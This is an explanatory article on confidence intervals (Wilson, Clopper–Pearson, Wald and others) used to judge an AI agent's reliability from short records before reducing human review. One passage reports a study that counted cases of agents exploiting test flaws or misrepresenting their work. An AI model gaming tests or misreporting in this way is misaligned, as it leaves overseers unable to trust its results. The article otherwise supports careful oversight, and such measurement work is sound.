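# Confidence intervals for judging an AI agent's reliability from few outcomes

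## What a short record shows, and why its average misleads

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions of its own, such as running commands, editing files or ordering medical tests. Its reliability on one kind of task is the share of such tasks it would complete correctly in the long run. A supervisor cannot observe that share directly and has only a record of the agent's outcomes so far, which is short for a new agent. A confidence interval is a range for that share, computed from the record, that allows for the effect of chance on a short run of outcomes. Statisticians worked out the main methods in the first half of the twentieth century, and people who deploy agents now use these methods to decide how closely to watch them.

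Usually, a person checks everything the agent does at first and must decide when to check less. Checking takes time, and people do it less carefully as it goes on. Claude Code, a programming agent, by default waits for the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, meaning that people keep clicking "approve" but stop looking closely at what they approve. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in hospitals, where busy clinicians cannot inspect every long consultation and requiring them to verify each case leads to habitual overriding.

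People relax the checking anyway, often by feel. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports Anthropic's usage figures: users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. A session count measures how used to the tool a person has become, not how often the tool is right. But *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that users are significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent has made a mistake.

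Some designers want to base an agent's authority, meaning what it may do without a person approving it first, on its record. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a system for running scientific workflows, requires a person to approve every workflow submission until there is evidence that the agent doesn't need correction. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests standing permissions on routine, reversible tasks for agents with, for example, a reputation score above a trusted threshold. Under either approach, someone has to decide from the record when to promote the agent, meaning give it more authority. The obvious method is to divide successes by tasks and promote the agent once the share looks high enough, but this works badly on short records.

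### Outcomes as trials

The standard model treats each task as a trial that ends in success or failure. It assumes that the agent succeeds on every trial with the same probability p, its true success rate, and that the outcomes are independent. Real tasks often don't meet these conditions. For example, one faulty tool can cause failures all afternoon. But the average misleads even when the model holds exactly.

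Under the model, the probability of k successes in n trials follows the binomial formula:

P(k successes in n trials) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability of one particular sequence of k successes and n − k failures, and C(n, k) is the number of such sequences. A perfect record has only one possible sequence, so the formula reduces to pⁿ.

The observed share k/n is the point estimate, the best guess of p. The two are easy to confuse because both are percentages called the "success rate", but p is a fixed property of the agent and the task, while k/n changes from one batch of tasks to the next. An agent with p = 0.8 that attempts ten tasks succeeds on exactly 8 with probability 0.302, so the point estimate is wrong about seven times in ten. The agent succeeds on 9 or 10 with probability 0.376, and a supervisor who sees only the average will then take it for a 90%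 or a 100% agent.

Perfect records are the most tempting, and they come cheap. The table gives the chance that an agent produces one.

| True success rate p | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.168 | 0.028 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.328 | 0.107 | 0.012 |
| 0.90 | 0.590 | 0.349 | 0.122 |
| 0.95 | 0.774 | 0.599 | 0.358 |

An agent that fails one task in five will get through its first five without a failure about a third of the time, and its first ten about a tenth of the time.

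Suppose a company tries out twenty such agents, all with p = 0.8, on five tasks each. On average, six or seven will have perfect records (20 × 0.328 = 6.6). If the company keeps only those, it is selecting for luck, because all twenty agents are equally reliable. Each agent it keeps will fail about twenty of its next hundred tasks. With ten tasks per agent, only about two will have perfect records, but the chance that at least one does is still about 90%. The more agents, prompts or configurations a team compares on short records, the more the winner's average will tend to overstate its reliability.

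The average also doesn't show the length of the record. Nine successes in 10 and 900 in 1,000 both give k/n = 0.9. The typical distance between k/n and p is the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.9, this is 0.095 after 10 tasks and 0.0095 after 1,000, so a hundred times as much data gives ten times the precision. An agent with p = 0.8 scores at least 9 of 10 in more than a third of attempts, so the shorter record is weak evidence against p = 0.8. The same agent scores at least 900 of 1,000 less than once in a trillion attempts, so the longer record all but rules that value out.

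### The law of small numbers

Even people with statistical training can fail to allow for this. *Belief in the law of small numbers* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1971) reports the results of a questionnaire given to psychologists at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association. One question described an experiment on 20 subjects with a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. Respondents estimated the probability that 10 further subjects, analyzed separately, would also give a significant result on a somewhat more lenient test. The median answer was 0.85, but a reasonable value is about 0.48. Only 9 of the 84 respondents answered between 0.40 and 0.60.

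Another question concerned a doctoral student who had tested 40 animals and found one striking and surprising effect. Of 75 respondents, 66 sensibly told him to repeat the experiment before publishing. The median respondent recommended using 20 animals, which is too few, because a repeat of that size has only slightly better than an even chance of reaching significance even if the effect is as large as it first looked. Tversky and Kahneman then asked what he should do if the 20 animals gave a weaker, insignificant result in the same direction. The most popular answer was to look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups, but that difference was well within what chance produces and needed no explanation. A reviewer who studies three failures in one week for signs that the agent has "got worse" may also be trying to explain chance variation.

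Tversky and Kahneman called the underlying error belief in the law of small numbers. The law of large numbers guarantees that very large samples resemble the population they come from, and people behave as if it covered small samples too. Their example, in which four of five infants prefer the same toy, is close to the agent's case. Many psychologists would feel some confidence in a preference at that point, yet a split at least that lopsided turns up three times in eight when infants have no preference. In *Subjective Probability*, Kahneman and Tversky (1972) explain why people give so little weight to the length of a record. People judge a sample by how closely it resembles its source, and sample size is not a property of the source, so it doesn't affect their judgment. On that account, 9 of 10 and 900 of 1,000 should feel much the same.

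The 1971 evidence is a questionnaire given to small groups, which Tversky and Kahneman did not claim were representative. *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (Benjamin, Moore and Rabin, 2017) reports similar results from experiments with money at stake. Participants overestimated how often short runs of coin flips come out balanced and underestimated how reliably large samples come out close to even. This suggests that people supervising an agent would trust the results of its first ten tasks too much and those of its first thousand too little, though neither study asked about agents. Tversky and Kahneman doubted that training could remove the bias. They recommended computing instead of guessing, and in particular reporting confidence limits.

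### Intervals, coverage and the lower bound

*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard definition. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over repeated samples, has a 95% probability of containing the true value, whatever that value is. If the agent worked through n fresh tasks of the same kind thousands of times, with p unchanged, and someone computed an interval from each batch, the share of intervals containing p would be the procedure's coverage. Because k is always a whole number, actual coverage rarely equals 95% exactly. It depends on p and n, and for some popular formulas it falls below 95%.

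A supervisor who is thinking of relaxing review mostly wants to avoid overestimating the agent. A one-sided lower bound suits this purpose. It is a number computed from the record that, at the 95% level, should exceed p in at most 5% of samples. The lower end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval is stricter, because that interval allows only about 2.5% for errors on each side.

An agent with true success rate p succeeds on all n of n tasks with probability pⁿ. Solving pⁿ = 0.05 for p gives the 95% lower confidence bound on that rate after a perfect record. The bound is 0.549 after 5 of 5 successes, 0.741 after 10 of 10, and 0.861 after 20 of 20, while the point estimate is 1.0 in all three cases. If the record includes failures, the bound is the value of p at which k or more successes in n tasks would have probability 0.05. For 9 of 10, it is 0.606.

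If p = 0.7 and n = 10, this bound exceeds p only when the record is perfect, which happens in 2.8% of samples. If p = 0.74, the bound is too high in 4.9% of samples. If p = 0.8, it is never too high, because even ten successes out of ten give a bound of only 0.741. The method is conservative, meaning that its error rate never exceeds the stated level, whatever p is. Other formulas, such as the Wilson score interval, give somewhat different bounds, and their error rates can exceed the stated level for some values of p.

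The "95%" in a 95% confidence bound describes the procedure before the data arrive. Once someone computes a lower bound of 0.741, that bound and p are both fixed numbers, so p either lies above it or does not. Morey and colleagues use the term "fundamental confidence fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that there is a 95% probability that p lies above the computed bound. Their shortest illustration is an absurd procedure for estimating a mean from two observations. If the first is larger than the second, the procedure reports an interval that covers every number, and otherwise it reports an empty one. The interval contains the true mean half the time, so it is a valid 50% interval, yet anyone who looks at the result knows whether it is right.

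An interval that does have a 95% probability of containing p is called a Bayesian credible interval. As *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains, computing one requires a further assumption, a prior distribution describing how probable each value of p was before the data came in.

The misreading is common among people who use intervals professionally. In *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues gave 120 researchers and 442 psychology students a set of statements about an interval. According to Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers (2018), the researchers endorsed on average more than three of six incorrect statements and did not clearly outperform students who had never had a statistics lecture. Critics have replied that some of the six statements could be correct, so the exact score is open to dispute.

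The difference matters for promotions. Suppose a company requires agents to show a success rate above a threshold of 0.74. It gives a hundred agents ten tasks each and promotes those with perfect records, whose lower bound of 0.741 is just above the threshold. Ninety of the agents have a true success rate of 0.74, and ten have a rate of 0.95. About four of the ninety and six of the ten are promoted. Fewer than 5% of the agents with a true rate of 0.74 pass, as the method guarantees, yet about four in ten promotions are false promotions, meaning that the agent's true success rate is at or below the threshold. The guarantee limits how often a bad agent passes, but the share of promoted agents that are bad also depends on how many bad agents were tested.

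### Granting authority on the lower bound

Jerzy Neyman, who laid the formal foundation for confidence intervals, offered them as rules for behaviour that keep error rates low over many uses. As Morey and colleagues recount, he denied that they justify any belief about the case at hand. A company that repeatedly decides which agents may act alone needs a rule of roughly this kind. The proposal is to let an agent act alone only when the lower bound on its true success rate, rather than its average, exceeds the threshold.

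Among agents that should not be promoted, the one most likely to be promoted under either rule has a true success rate p exactly at the threshold. Suppose both are 0.8. A supervisor who promotes whenever the observed success rate k/n is above 0.8 will wrongly promote this agent with probability 0.328 after five tasks and 0.376 after ten. The probability approaches one half as the record grows, because the average of a long record is about as likely to fall just above the true rate as just below it. If the supervisor instead promotes only when a conservative 95% lower bound is above 0.8, the probability is 0.05 or less for any record length fixed in advance.

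Recent designs for deploying agents already use lower confidence bounds this way. Qiu and colleagues let a diagnosis skip clinician review only if the one-sided 95% Wilson lower bound on the share of correct diagnoses among accepted cases is at least 95%. *READY or Not* (2026), which covers agents in businesses, qualifies a policy for deployment only if its 95% lower confidence bound on held-out cases reaches a target. In one analysis, the target was 0.76 and there were 375 held-out cases.

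With a threshold of 0.8 and the bound worked out above, the rule keeps every agent under full review through its first ten tasks, even a reliable one. An agent with a true success rate of 0.99 will most likely finish all ten without a failure, but that record gives a lower bound of only 0.741.

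## Computing the Wilson interval and its lower bound

For a record with failures in it, finding the exact bound means solving for p in a sum of binomial probabilities, which usually takes a computer. The Wilson score interval needs only a formula that fits in a spreadsheet cell. Edwin Bidwell Wilson set out the method in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference* (1927). NIST, the US standards agency, called it the Agresti–Coull method in earlier versions of its statistics handbook. Most statisticians now use that name for a similar but different method, so an older rule that cites Agresti–Coull may be referring to the Wilson interval.

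### From a test to a formula

One way to build a confidence interval is to test every possible value of p against the record and keep the values that the test does not reject. Wilson's interval uses the score test. For each candidate p, the test measures how far the observed share k/n lies from p, in units of the standard deviation that k/n would have if p were the true success rate. That standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). Over many samples, k/n roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve around p, and it lands within 1.96 standard deviations of p about 95% of the time. Writing z for the cut-off, here 1.96, the test keeps a candidate p when

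|k/n − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

Neither side can be negative, so squaring both changes nothing:

(k/n − p)² ≤ z²p(1 − p)/n

Multiplying out and collecting the powers of p gives

(1 + z²/n)p² − (2k/n + z²/n)p + (k/n)² ≤ 0

The left side is a parabola in p that opens upwards, so it is zero or negative only between its two roots. Those roots are the ends of the interval. The quadratic formula gives them as a centre plus or minus a half-width, and multiplying top and bottom by n puts both in terms of counts:

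centre = (k + z²/2) / (n + z²)

half-width = z/(n + z²) · √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

Papers usually print the formula in terms of k/n, with 1 + z²/n in the denominators. It gives the same numbers.

The test calculates the standard deviation from the candidate rate p, not the observed share k/n. If p were the true rate, the standard deviation of k/n would be exactly √(p(1 − p)/n). Replacing p with k/n in this formula gives misleading intervals for the very records a supervisor is most likely to see. After a perfect record, even one of only five successes, k/n is 1 and the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100% and wrongly rules out any chance of failure.

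The error is harder to see when an agent succeeds on 9 of 10 tasks. The estimated spread is then 0.095, and an interval built on it has a lower bound of 0.71. That interval excludes p = 0.65, even though an agent with that success rate has a spread of 0.151 over ten tasks and would score 9 or better about one time in twelve. The Wilson interval has a lower bound of 0.60, so it includes 0.65.

The interval is centred on the share of successes you get after adding z²/2 successes and z²/2 failures to the real record, rather than on k/n. At z = 1.96, that is about two of each. The additions pull the centre towards one half, but the pull weakens as the record grows. They make up 28% of the total with ten real tasks and 0.4% with a thousand. They come from the algebra rather than from an assumption that the agent is mediocre. They arise because the spread of k/n is largest when p is one half and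 shrinks towards 0 and 1.

### The one-sided bound, worked through

A two-sided 95% interval uses z = 1.96, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. A one-sided 95% lower bound instead allows a 5% chance that a lucky record puts the bound above the agent's true success rate. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so the calculation uses z = 1.645 and keeps only the lower of the two roots.

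Take the record of 9 successes in 10 tasks. With z = 1.645, z² is 2.706 and z²/2 is 1.353.

- Centre: (9 + 1.353) / (10 + 2.706) = 10.353 / 12.706 = 0.815
- Under the square root: 9 × 1/10 + 2.706/4 = 0.900 + 0.676 = 1.576, whose root is 1.256
- Half-width: (1.645 / 12.706) × 1.256 = 0.163
- Lower bound: 0.815 − 0.163 = 0.652

We can check the lower bound of 0.652 directly. If p were 0.652, the standard deviation of k/n over ten tasks would be 0.151, and the observed 0.9 would be 0.248, or 1.645 standard deviations, above p. For any lower p, the observed rate would be more than 1.645 standard deviations above p, so the test would reject that value.

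For a perfect record the formula collapses. With k = n the square root is just z/2, and the lower bound becomes

n / (n + z²)

So the lower bound after a perfect record is z²/(n + z²) below 1. The next table gives the one-sided bound for several records, alongside the lower end of the two-sided 95% interval.

| Record | Point estimate | One-sided 95% bound (z = 1.645) | Lower end of two-sided 95% interval (z = 1.96) |
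|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.649 | 0.566 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.652 | 0.596 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.787 | 0.722 |
| 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.881 | 0.839 |
| 50 of 50 | 1.00 | 0.949 | 0.929 |
| 95 of 100 | 0.95 | 0.901 | 0.888 |

In the one-sided column, 5 of 5 and 9 of 10 have almost the same lower bound. The first agent has a higher success rate, but its record is half as long, and these differences nearly cancel. A supervisor who compares only averages would therefore overrate its advantage. The agent with 95 successes in 100 tasks has a higher bound than the one with 20 in 20.

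The one-sided Wilson lower bounds are higher than the exact bounds for the same records (0.652 against 0.606 for 9 successes in 10). The Wilson bound's error rate can exceed 5% because the normal curve only approximates the binomial.

### Two numbers called "95%"

The last two columns of the table are both labeled "95%", and published rules do not always specify which one to use. The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is a one-sided 97.5% bound. If the threshold for promotion is 0.75, an agent with 10 successes in 10 tasks passes on the one-sided 95% bound (0.787) but fails on the two-sided one (0.722). For perfect records, the two-sided interval requires 42% more tasks to reach the same lower bound, because the required n is proportional to z².

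*Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) mixes one-sided and two-sided labels. It reports a "Wilson 95% upper bound" of 0.000384 on the false-alarm rate of a security check for agents, after no false alarms in 10,000 trials. An upper bound on the failure rate is one minus the lower bound on the success rate, and with no failures in n trials it equals z²/(n + z²). The reported figure uses z = 1.96, the value for a two-sided 95% interval, whereas a one-sided 95% upper bound would be 0.000271. The paper defines its z, so a careful reader can find the discrepancy, but the label alone would mislead. This mistake is cautious because the reported bound is higher than a one-sided bound would be. The opposite mistake, treating a one-sided bound as the end of a two-sided interval, would make the evidence seem stronger than it is.

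Qiu and colleagues report two-sided Wilson intervals when they describe how accurate their clinical agents were, but use the one-sided lower bound to decide whether to let diagnoses through without review. At their sample sizes, this choice can change the decision. Their smallest calibration group had 60 accepted cases. If all 60 were correct, the one-sided lower bound would be 0.957 and the lower end of the two-sided interval would be 0.940, so the group would meet a 95% target only under the one-sided bound.

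*READY or Not* specifies a one-sided 95% bound and names the exact method used to compute it. *AgentCIScope* (2026), which measures how often agents leak private information, gives z = 1.96 for 95% two-sided coverage. Either description lets a reader reproduce the number.

*Toward Agentic Governance* (2026), on how agents intervene in public forums, generally uses z = 1.96 but switches to the one-sided value when every trial succeeds or every trial fails, because a perfect record leaves no room for error on the upper side. The switch raises the lower bounds of perfect records relative to others. 20 of 20 gets a lower bound of 0.881 and 19 of 20 gets 0.764, but 0.042 of that gap comes from the change of z rather than the extra failure. An organisation that ranks agents by their bounds should use the same z for all of them.

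Most software returns two-sided intervals. Asking it for a 90% interval and reading off the lower end gives the one-sided 95% bound.

### What one failure costs

On a short record, a single failure moves the bound a long way. The figures below are one-sided 95% Wilson bounds.

| Tasks | No failures | One failure | Fall in the bound | Fall in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.787 | 0.652 | 0.135 | 0.100 |
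| 30 | 0.917 | 0.864 | 0.054 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.974 | 0.956 | 0.017 | 0.010 |

The lower bound falls more than the average does because a failure also widens the interval. The term k(n − k)/n under the square root is zero for a perfect record and close to 1 with one failure. An agent that fails once in its first ten tasks needs nine more successes in a row to raise its lower bound above 0.787, the bound for ten successes out of ten.

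The bound is this sensitive because ten tasks provide little evidence, though that is unwelcome to a team whose agent fails once after a week of good work. With a threshold of 0.75, an agent passes after ten tasks only if it has had no failures, and an agent with p = 0.9 has about a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten tasks. Whoever labels the outcomes may also affect the decision more than they realise. If nine tasks succeeded and a reviewer counts a borderline tenth as a success rather than a failure, the bound rises by 0.135.

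### Why papers on agents report it

Much of the recent use of Wilson intervals is by people who test agents a few times on each task and often see all successes or all failures. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) study agents that operate a computer or phone through its screen. They reject the common Wald interval, which puts k/n in place of p in the standard deviation, because it shrinks to a single point when every run has the same result. They recommend Wilson's interval for repeated runs of one task in one fixed set-up, and say its coverage stays close to the stated level even with three runs. Three successes in three runs give an interval of 44–100%, which is too wide to be very informative but reflects how much uncertainty remains after three runs.

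The Wilson interval is too narrow for a whole benchmark's score if it treats all the runs as independent. Tasks in the same app share menus and layouts, so an agent tends to pass or fail them together. An interval for the overall score can instead be computed by resampling the data level by level.

*HealthCraft* (2026), a simulated emergency department for training and testing medical agents, gives a different reason. It prefers Wilson intervals to the normal approximation when successes or failures are few, and to the exact method because they are less conservative. According to the paper, their error rate still stays within the stated level at around 200 trials, the sample size that matters for its benchmark.

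A rate of zero needs an interval as much as a perfect score does. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) counted the passed tasks in which an agent had exploited a flaw in the test or misrepresented its work. On one set of coding tasks, they found no such case among the 96 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had passed. The 95% Wilson interval for 0 of 96 is 0–3.8%, whereas the Wald interval is 0–0%. By the Wilson interval, the result is compatible with a rate of one in thirty.

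### Reading two intervals side by side

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simulated cyberattacks. One of these, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) completed it in 6 of 10.

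Twice as many finishes sounds like a large improvement. The two-sided 95% Wilson intervals are much less definite:

| Checkpoint | Finished | Average | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| Newer | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |

Each interval covers about half the scale, and every value from 31% to 60% lies in both. Both records are consistent with a single success rate of 45%. If the nine finishes were distributed at random among the twenty attempts, ten per checkpoint, the checkpoints' totals would differ by three or more in 37% of cases. So these twenty attempts alone do not establish that the newer checkpoint is better at this attack.

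They don't establish that the two are equal either, since the same records are consistent with true rates of 20% and 75%. Overlap is a poor test because intervals can overlap even when the difference is fairly clear. If the results had been 2 of 10 and 8 of 10, the intervals would have been 6–51% and 49–94%, which still overlap slightly. Yet if the agents were equally reliable, a gap that large would occur by chance only 2.3% of the time. Comparing intervals too readily suggests no difference because it allows both rates to be at the ends of their intervals nearest each other, which is unlikely. Testing the difference directly is a more reliable way to tell whether one agent is better than another.

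Chen, Hadfield and colleagues (2026) ran several robot systems for 42 trials each in *VoLo*, and their results include both situations. A robot-control model on its own succeeded in 14.3% of trials (Wilson interval 6.7–27.8%). Their full system, which puts a planning agent in charge of that model and other tools, succeeded in 42.9% (29.1–57.8%). These intervals don't overlap, which is good evidence of a real difference if the trials are independent. Two reduced versions of the full system succeeded in 45.2% and 40.5% of trials. Chen and colleagues note that the intervals for the three versions overlap heavily and conclude that ranking them would take many more tasks and trials, although the full system had beaten both reduced versions in simulation.

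The same caution applies to equal scores. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions sceptics who note that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. On "The Last Ones", GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, the same as the earlier Mythos checkpoint. But each result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 11% to 60%, so the tie is weak evidence about whether the two models are equally capable.

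AISI had more evidence than these counts when it called the newer checkpoint stronger. That checkpoint also finished 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a second simulated attack that no model had finished before. AISI also charts the average number of steps completed, with a shaded band from the worst run to the best. This band is not a confidence interval, since it can only stay the same or widen as runs are added, while a confidence interval tends to narrow.

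For a cyberattack, the upper bound is the cautious one, because defenders fear a success. The one-sided 95% upper bound for 3 successes in 10 attempts is 56%. A defender who had planned for 56% in April, rather than the 30% average, would have been much less surprised by the newer checkpoint's 6 of 10.

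## Choosing among the interval methods

There are many alternatives to the Wilson interval. The methods give nearly the same answer on records of several thousand tasks, but differ on an agent's first twenty. After 19 successes in 20, the one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.784 by one standard method and 0.870 by another. If the agent has to show a success rate above 0.8, whether it passes depends on which method the company uses.

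### Wald and Agresti–Coull

Most introductory textbooks teach the Wald interval. Its lower bound is

k/n − z√((k/n)(1 − k/n)/n)

The Wald interval shrinks to a single point after a perfect record and can extend past 100% after a near-perfect one. For 19 successes in 20 trials, the two-sided 95% interval reaches 105%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both faults on a real benchmark of 20 questions that test how language models use software tools. The paper calls the Wald interval the CLT interval, after the central limit theorem, which justifies using the normal curve for large samples.

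Alan Agresti and Brent Coull's method, from 1998, keeps the Wald formula but first adds z²/2 successes and z²/2 failures to the record:

p̃ − z√(p̃(1 − p̃)/(n + z²)), where p̃ = (k + z²/2)/(n + z²)

The Agresti–Coull interval has the same centre, p̃, as Wilson's interval and is never shorter. For 5 successes in 5 trials, the one-sided lower bound is 0.599 with Agresti–Coull and 0.649 with Wilson.

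### Clopper–Pearson and mid-p

The exact bound used so far is the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Statisticians call it exact because it uses binomial probabilities rather than the normal curve. Its coverage is at least 95% for every p but can be higher.

*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) gives the exact bound as the 5% quantile of a beta distribution (a family of curves over the values from 0 to 1) with parameters k and n − k + 1. In a spreadsheet, this is BETA.INV(0.05, k, n−k+1), so the exact bound takes no more work than Wilson's.

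The mid-p method is a less strict version. Clopper and Pearson count the full probability of the observed record along with that of every better one. Mid-p counts only half the probability of the observed record:

P(more than k successes) + ½ · P(exactly k successes) = 0.05

After a perfect record, the mid-p equation becomes ½pⁿ = 0.05, so the lower bound is 0.1^(1/n) instead of 0.05^(1/n). For 5 successes in 5 trials, that is 0.631 instead of 0.549. The higher bound does not guarantee at least 95% coverage.

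### Bayesian bounds and the bootstrap

A Bayesian bound starts from a prior distribution for p and updates it with the record. Under a uniform prior, all success rates from 0 to 1 are equally plausible, and the lower bound is the 5% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. This equals the exact bound for the same record with one more successful trial added. For 10 of 10, the uniform-prior bound is 0.762, which is also the exact bound for 11 of 11.

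The Jeffreys prior puts more weight than the uniform prior on success rates close to 0 and 1. It gives rates above 0.9 a 20% chance, compared with 10% under the uniform prior. Its bound uses the beta parameters k + ½ and n − k + ½, and is higher than the uniform prior's when every trial succeeds. For 5 successes in 5 trials, the bound is 0.694 with the Jeffreys prior and 0.607 with the uniform prior.

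The bootstrap estimates the spread by resampling the record instead of using a formula. A computer draws n outcomes at random from the record, putting each one back before the next draw, and calculates the success rate. It repeats this thousands of times, and the lower bound is the value that 5% of the results fall below. A perfect record contains no failures to draw, so every resample is perfect and the bound is 100%, as with Wald.

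The table gives the one-sided 95% lower bound for two records. It also gives the chance that an agent whose true success rate is just below each bound would have a record at least that good. Such a record would put the bound above the agent's true rate. With a valid 95% bound, this happens at most 5% of the time.

| Method | Bound for 10 of 10 | Chance of error | Bound for 19 of 20 | Chance of error |
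|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 1.000 | near 100% | 0.870 | 24.6% |
| Bootstrap | 1.000 | near 100% | 0.850 | 17.6% |
| Jeffreys | 0.829 | 15.4% | 0.820 | 10.3% |
| Mid-p | 0.794 | 10.0% | 0.811 | 8.5% |
| Wilson | 0.787 | 9.1% | 0.804 | 7.5% |
| Uniform prior | 0.762 | 6.6% | 0.793 | 6.0% |
| Agresti–Coull | 0.751 | 5.7% | 0.791 | 5.8% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.741 | 5.0% | 0.784 | 5.0% |

Only Clopper–Pearson keeps the error rate within 5% for every true success rate. The two Bayesian methods have a 5% error rate on average over agents whose success rates are distributed as the prior assumes, and for some true success rates their error rate is higher.

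### What the coverage studies found

Statisticians who compare these methods usually rank Wilson and Jeffreys near the top and Clopper–Pearson well down the list. In the most influential comparison, *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001), Brown, Cai and DasGupta calculated coverage directly instead of simulating it. For a given p and n, they found the interval for every possible number of successes, then added up the binomial probabilities of the numbers whose intervals contained p. They repeated this over a fine grid of values of p.

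The Wald interval's coverage is erratic. With n = 100, the nominal 95% interval contains the true value with probability 0.952 when p = 0.106, but 0.911 when p = 0.107. Coverage can also fall as data accumulate. With p = 0.5, it is 0.951 after 17 trials, 0.904 after 18 and 0.919 after 40.

The Wald interval does worst when failures are rare. Suppose an agent fails one task in 200. As its record grows, the interval's coverage of the failure rate climbs to 0.945 at 591 tasks, then drops to 0.792 at 592. The drop comes from records with exactly one failure, for which the upper end of the interval is about 2.96/n, where n is the number of tasks. At 592 tasks, this upper end falls below the true rate of 0.005, so the interval no longer contains it. Such records have a probability of 0.153, which accounts for the whole drop.

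Textbooks try to guard against this with rules of thumb, such as requiring at least five expected successes and five expected failures. Brown and colleagues collected the rules from 11 popular texts and found them unreliable. For example, with p = 0.5 and n = 40, the expected counts are 20 successes and 20 failures, yet coverage is only 0.919. They advised against using the Wald interval at all.

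"Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion" recommends Wilson or Jeffreys intervals for records of up to 40 trials. Coverage of both stays fairly close to 95% except when the true success rate is very near 0 or 1, and their average widths are almost the same. For longer records, the paper recommends Agresti–Coull because the three methods then perform alike and it is the simplest to explain. For records of up to about 20 trials, Agresti–Coull intervals are on average 0.02 to 0.04 wider than Jeffreys intervals.

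Bowyer and colleagues reached similar conclusions for tests of language models. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, then simulated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated this five times. The Wald and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate too rarely, especially in the smaller sets. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior did well at every size, and they recommend either. They advise against Clopper–Pearson intervals, which they consider too wide.

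The simulation drew its success rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian interval assumes. This guarantees that the interval's average coverage equals the stated level, so its result partly follows from the simulation's design. The result for Wilson's interval is more informative because that interval does not assume a distribution of success rates.

### From two sides to one

Both studies judged two-sided intervals. A good two-sided interval can still have a poor lower end, because coverage doesn't distinguish intervals that lie entirely above p from those that lie entirely below it.

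For an agent with a true success rate of p = 0.9, the two-sided 95% Wilson interval from 20 tasks contains 0.9 in 95.7% of samples, close to the nominal 95%. The other 4.3% are all samples with 15 or fewer successes, whose intervals lie entirely below 0.9. No interval lies entirely above 0.9, because even 20 successes in 20 tasks give a lower end of 0.839. The errors are therefore all on one side, instead of about 2.5% on each side.

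Brown and colleagues acknowledged this when the statistician Malay Ghosh raised one-sided accuracy in a comment on their paper. They replied that the Wilson interval's errors on the two sides largely cancel out, so its overall coverage can be accurate even when neither side is. They took no firm position on whether an interval should also be accurate on each side, but suggested that it might need to be when people use its ends separately. A company that promotes agents based on a lower bound is using one end separately.

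Liu and Kott, in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, compared ten methods using samples of 30. They found that Wilson's lower bound is systematically biased, exceeding p more often than the stated error rate when p is small and less often when p is large. Thresholds for promotion are usually high, so the bound tends to be cautious near them, but the error at a particular value of p may not follow this tendency.

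With 30 tasks, the Wilson bound is 0.917 after a perfect record and 0.864 after one failure. If p lies between them, the bound exceeds p only when the record is perfect, which happens with probability p³⁰. This error rate rises from 1.2% at p = 0.864 to 7.5% at p = 0.917, and averages about 3.5% across the range. Just above 0.917, it falls to zero because no record gives a bound that high. Because a company has one threshold, the error rate at that threshold matters rather than the average.

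The jagged pattern affects the other methods too. Liu and Kott found that Jeffreys lower bounds cover p much too rarely at some values of p near 0 and 1. Mid-p did reasonably well for high success rates, but they had used the Clopper–Pearson bound for perfect records instead of mid-p's own. They preferred two methods designed for one-sided use, one by Cai and one of their own. Even so, the coverage of these methods fell as low as 88% and 90.1% for high success rates.

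### Perfect records and the rule of three

Wilson's one-sided 95% lower bound after n straight successes is n/(n + 2.706). An agent whose true success rate is just below that value completes all n tasks with probability close to (n/(n + 2.706))ⁿ. That probability should be at most 5%, but it is always higher.

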